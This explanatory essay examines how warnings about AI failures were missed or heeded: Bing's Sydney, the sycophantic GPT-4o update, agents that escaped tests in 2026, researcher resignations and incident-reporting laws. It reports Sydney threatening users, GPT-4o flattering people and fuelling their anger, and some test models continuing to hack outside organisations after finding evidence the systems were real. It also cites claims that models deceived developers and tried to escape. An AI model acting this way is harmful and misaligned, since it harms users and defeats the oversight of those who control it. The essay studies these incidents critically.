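Sydney was Microsoft's code name for a chatbot it was adding to its search engine, Bing. According to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023), a company spokesperson said Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum about an argument with the bot.

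According to The Decoder, a user said that the humanoid robot Sophia was better than Bing's AI, and the bot became rude. When the user threatened to report it, it replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative seemed not to know what the users were talking about and asked if it was a Bing issue.

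Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on 7 February and opened it to a limited group. Some people in that group, including the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose, soon published similar conversations.

| Date | Event | Days since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2022 | A user posts the complaint | 0 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches the new Bing | 76 |
| 17 February | Microsoft limits the length of chats | 86 |
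| 19 February | An executive says nobody had complained | 88 |
| 20 February | The November complaint attracts public attention | 89 |

The executive, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". This argument from silence fails the last of Goldberg's conditions, because the complaints existed but had not reached him. The next day Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, linked to the November thread. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

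Other people at Microsoft apparently knew more. The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix hostile replies, some dating from November. Digital Trends, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes warnings from OpenAI, which supplied the technology. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation that found Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without clearance from a safety board it had set up with OpenAI. If these reports are right, Microsoft had several chances to learn of the problem before the launch.

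User ratings were unlikely to reveal the bot's hostility. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, Microsoft said that 71 per cent of users had given the bot's answers a thumbs-up. It said the odd replies came in sessions of 15 or more questions and took "a lot of prompting". Microsoft soon added that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. If 1 per cent of a million conversations were very long, and one in ten of those turned hostile, there would be 1,000 hostile conversations, but they could lower the approval rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. If one in 200 of the users involved posted about it, the forum would get five complaints.

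Microsoft responded quickly to the published conversations. Ten days after the launch, it limited users to five questions per session and 50 a day. The only known harm was some unpleasant conversations. Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for being surprised. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn another chatbot within a day because it was posting racist abuse, and other companies had had similar failures. Given this record, the prior probability of trouble was high enough that even one complaint was a good reason to look further.

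Microsoft did not at first reveal that it had tested the bot in India, so few people elsewhere knew it had users they could ask. Outsiders' silence before February was therefore no evidence that the bot behaved well.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

At OpenAI in April 2025, the people who noticed a problem did reach the people who made the decision. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and also reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

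OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

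Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy by name, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. Managers gave the test results more weight than the expert testers' impressions.

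OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It published its full explanation on 2 May.

Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers. The trials deserved little weight because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to help judge it. A flattering model would probably do well in such trials whether or not it was good for people.

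We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose that 5 per cent of updates have a serious fault of this kind. Testers say that something feels off about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 15 per cent of the sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. Users like 90 per cent of the flattering updates and 70 per cent of the sound ones, a ratio of 1.29. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds of a fault are:

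1/19 × 4 × 1.29 = 0.27, a probability of about 21 per cent

Someone who assumed that users would like only 20 per cent of faulty updates would use a ratio of 0.29 instead:

1/19 × 4 × 0.29 = 0.06, a probability of about 6 per cent

The first estimate would have justified delaying the update for a week to investigate, while the second makes releasing it look much more reasonable. The result also depends on how often testers object to updates that turn out to be fine, which OpenAI does not disclose. If they object to 60 per cent of updates whether or not they are faulty, their ratio is 1 and the probability of a fault is only about 6 per cent, even with the better reading of the user trials.

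OpenAI called the release the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the metrics are good.

Before 24 April, the lack of public complaints showed nothing, because only staff and a few users had tried the update. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle. Once everyone had the update, OpenAI saw the problem after only two days of feedback.

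### The disclosures of July 2026

By 2026 AI companies were testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had got out of a test and broken into another company's systems. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, little more than a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its models had hacked three outside organisations, none of which had noticed.

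The cases do not show that the models escaped to pursue aims of their own. Anthropic had relaxed the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The models were also told they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm running the tests. Some older models carried on after finding evidence that they had reached the real internet, while the newest model involved stopped. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that the companies had not contained their tests, but weaker evidence about what a model would do if it knew the target was real.

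Before the review, the lack of any known incident at Anthropic was almost worthless as evidence. If each of the three incidents occurred in a single run, about one run in 47,000 was affected. An employee who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only a 2 per cent chance of finding one:

1 − (1 − 3/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.02

The victims could not report what they had not noticed, and Anthropic had the records but had not yet searched them for this. In the ozone case, NASA's team noticed the anomaly because someone was counting flags. A competitor's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look by giving everyone else a specific thing to look for.

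More cases soon followed. Meta disclosed a similar one in early August, and *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) described further incidents that OpenAI and the British government's AI safety institute disclosed on the same day. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic said they were pausing some tests while they improved monitoring.

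### The resignations and warnings of September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself, and were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the reach of his post with that of two earlier resignations:

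| Date | Researcher | Company | Views of the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | More than 100 million within days |

Lichtenberg finds little new in Coxon's argument. More senior people had made similar arguments, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. But by September 2026 many Americans had turned against the industry for another reason, the rapid building of data centres. In polls, 71 per cent or more opposed a local data centre.

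Lichtenberg also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so he concludes that Coxon's huge audience does not make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton. By the same reasoning, if similar warnings can reach one million people or a hundred million depending on the timing, the small response to Sharma was not evidence that he was wrong.

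It is more useful to ask what each speaker could have known and what he stood to gain. People often suspect AI companies of exaggerating the power of their products to attract investors. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left the company two months before his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This makes it more likely that he was sincere, though he could still have been mistaken.

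Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. His statement about the plan is good evidence, because he is well placed to know whether one exists and has no obvious motive to deny it. His extinction estimate is a forecast that nobody can yet check. Two more Anthropic researchers supported Coxon's account, but they are not independent witnesses, because they and their colleagues have heard the same arguments for years.

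ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry should slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The same weekend, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that development should be slower than it could be, but said that this did not mean stopping. Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

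More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the American government in a letter in July, about six weeks before Coxon's post, to support tools for pacing development. The delay was more than three years if counted from Hinton's resignation, and 75 years if counted from 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control, though for most of that time nobody had a system on which to test the idea.

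### Has the world already ignored its warning shots?

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an incident that does little harm but convinces people of a much greater danger. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that in laboratory tests models have already deceived their developers and tried to escape, and that the world has responded with "a collective shrug".

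Yudkowsky and Soares offer several reasons. The incidents were rare and happened in contrived situations, and the models might only have been playing a role. Developers also have an incentive to play down bad news. More fundamentally, they think that an AI too weak to be dangerous may never do anything clearly alarming, and that one strong enough to be dangerous would not give a warning. If a weaker system did cause a disaster, people might wrongly conclude, for example, that they need a more capable AI to protect them.

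They add that even a clear warning helps only people who understand their technology well enough to learn from it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers identified the probable cause and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update is a partial exception. It identified the training changes that probably caused the model's flattery, but did not trace the flattery to anything inside the model.

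In *The Lemoine Effect*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each concern too early, and that others rightly dismiss it but then keep dismissing it out of habit after the technology has improved. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying that a chatbot was sentient.

The events of 2026 count against part of this account. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". In July 2026 it was news around the world, and companies searched their records and paused some tests. Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop building more powerful models, and they can fairly reply that this did not happen. But someone may have heard the warnings, weighed them and decided that slowing down was enough, which would be a disagreement about the danger rather than neglect.

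The writer Gwern Branwen objects to waiting for a warning shot for a different reason. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, he argues that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion about it, not an observation. Since a warning shot by definition does no serious harm, a sceptic can always call it a minor bug. Someone who promises to worry after a warning shot therefore hasn't said what evidence would convince him.

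Branwen's main example is Sydney, a bot that threatened people. Everyone knew it could not carry out the threats, so they laughed, much as adults do when a small child threatens to kill them. Microsoft patched the behaviour, and people made jokes and songs about it. Branwen compares this to the normalization of deviance, which Vaughan saw in the decisions about Challenger's O-rings.

He is right that incidents have to be interpreted, but the circularity is avoidable. People can say in advance what they would expect to see if a danger were real, and how surprising it would be otherwise. Sydney's insults would be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a model that has learned from countless online arguments might well produce insults even if it poses no wider danger. A model that broke into a company's network after being clearly told not to touch real systems would be much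 stronger evidence. The July incidents fall somewhere in between, because the models had been told that nothing they could reach was real.

### Was the alarm about Mythos overstated?

Some warnings get a large response before anyone knows whether they deserve it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Mythos and said the model had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Officials in several countries met banks to discuss the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models.

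Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (20 May 2026) found that security specialists were calmer. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called Mythos a real advance but said its known practical effects did not justify the reaction. A researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more flaws than people could handle for months, if not years. The hard part was confirming the flaws and fixing them without breaking anything. *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) had reported a similar view from an industry veteran in April, and the backlog in Anthropic's ledger that November supported this view.

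Reuters also gives evidence on the other side. Banks were fixing scores of weaknesses, and the researcher who played down the novelty said Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, so less skilled people could use it. On 11 May, Google said it had caught a major criminal group using AI to find an unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale.

The lack of a wave of attacks in the first month is weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected organisations, so a quiet month was likely whether or not the model would be dangerous in criminal hands. Defenders were also using the time to fix flaws, and a warning that leads people to prevent harm can look like a false alarm afterwards. The specialists had a better reason to doubt that Mythos would transform hacking immediately, because they knew how much criminals could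 already do without it. A former FBI official told Reuters that some ransomware attacks took less than an hour.

The two sides also had different interests. Anthropic's warning increased the company's standing as well as the sense of danger, while some of the sceptics sell competing ways to find flaws. Neither fact shows who was right. But with Mythos, unlike with Sydney, many qualified people heard the warning, some of them could test the model, and they responded publicly within weeks, so their disagreement is much more informative than silence would have been.

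### Rules that require an answer

In the cases of Sydney and GPT-4o, nobody outside the company responsible could require it to respond to a warning. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, creates formal channels for some warnings. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also let employees who work on these risks report dangers anonymously, and must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on the company's response.

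If the law gives a company a month to respond to an employee's report, an employee who has heard nothing by then knows that the report has gone astray or that the company is breaking the law. Either is a reason to take the report elsewhere. Without a deadline, she could wait for years without learning anything from the silence.

The law covers only a narrow range of events. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the protection for employees applies to dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. Sydney's insults and GPT-4o's flattery would not have qualified. The July break-ins, which apparently injured nobody, probably would not have counted as a loss of control either. If Branwen's argument is right, a rule that defines incidents by the harm they cause will miss most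 warning shots.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Separate EU rules protect whistleblowers and normally entitle them to feedback within three months. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which lists Coxon's resignation under the title *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). The monitor makes warnings easier to find later, but nobody has to reply to them.

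These systems mostly serve companies and their staff. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a way for outsiders to report flaws in AI systems, with a standard report format, legal protection for people who investigate in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw. The Bing forum had none of these. Gupta, who complained in November 2022, reached a representative who did not recognise the product.

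Little evidence exists yet on whether such channels work. California's emergency services office does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027. The best evidence that sharing reports helps comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find three incidents that nobody had noticed. But a channel is useless if a company can bypass it, as Microsoft reportedly did with the joint safety board in India. A channel can also receive more reports than anyone has time to check, as the maintainers of open-source software have found.

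Outside auditors could look for problems that nobody has reported. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Their value will depend on what the companies let them see. An auditor who could search all of Anthropic's test records might have found the three break-ins before July, but one who saw only a sample of 1,000 records would almost certainly have missed them.
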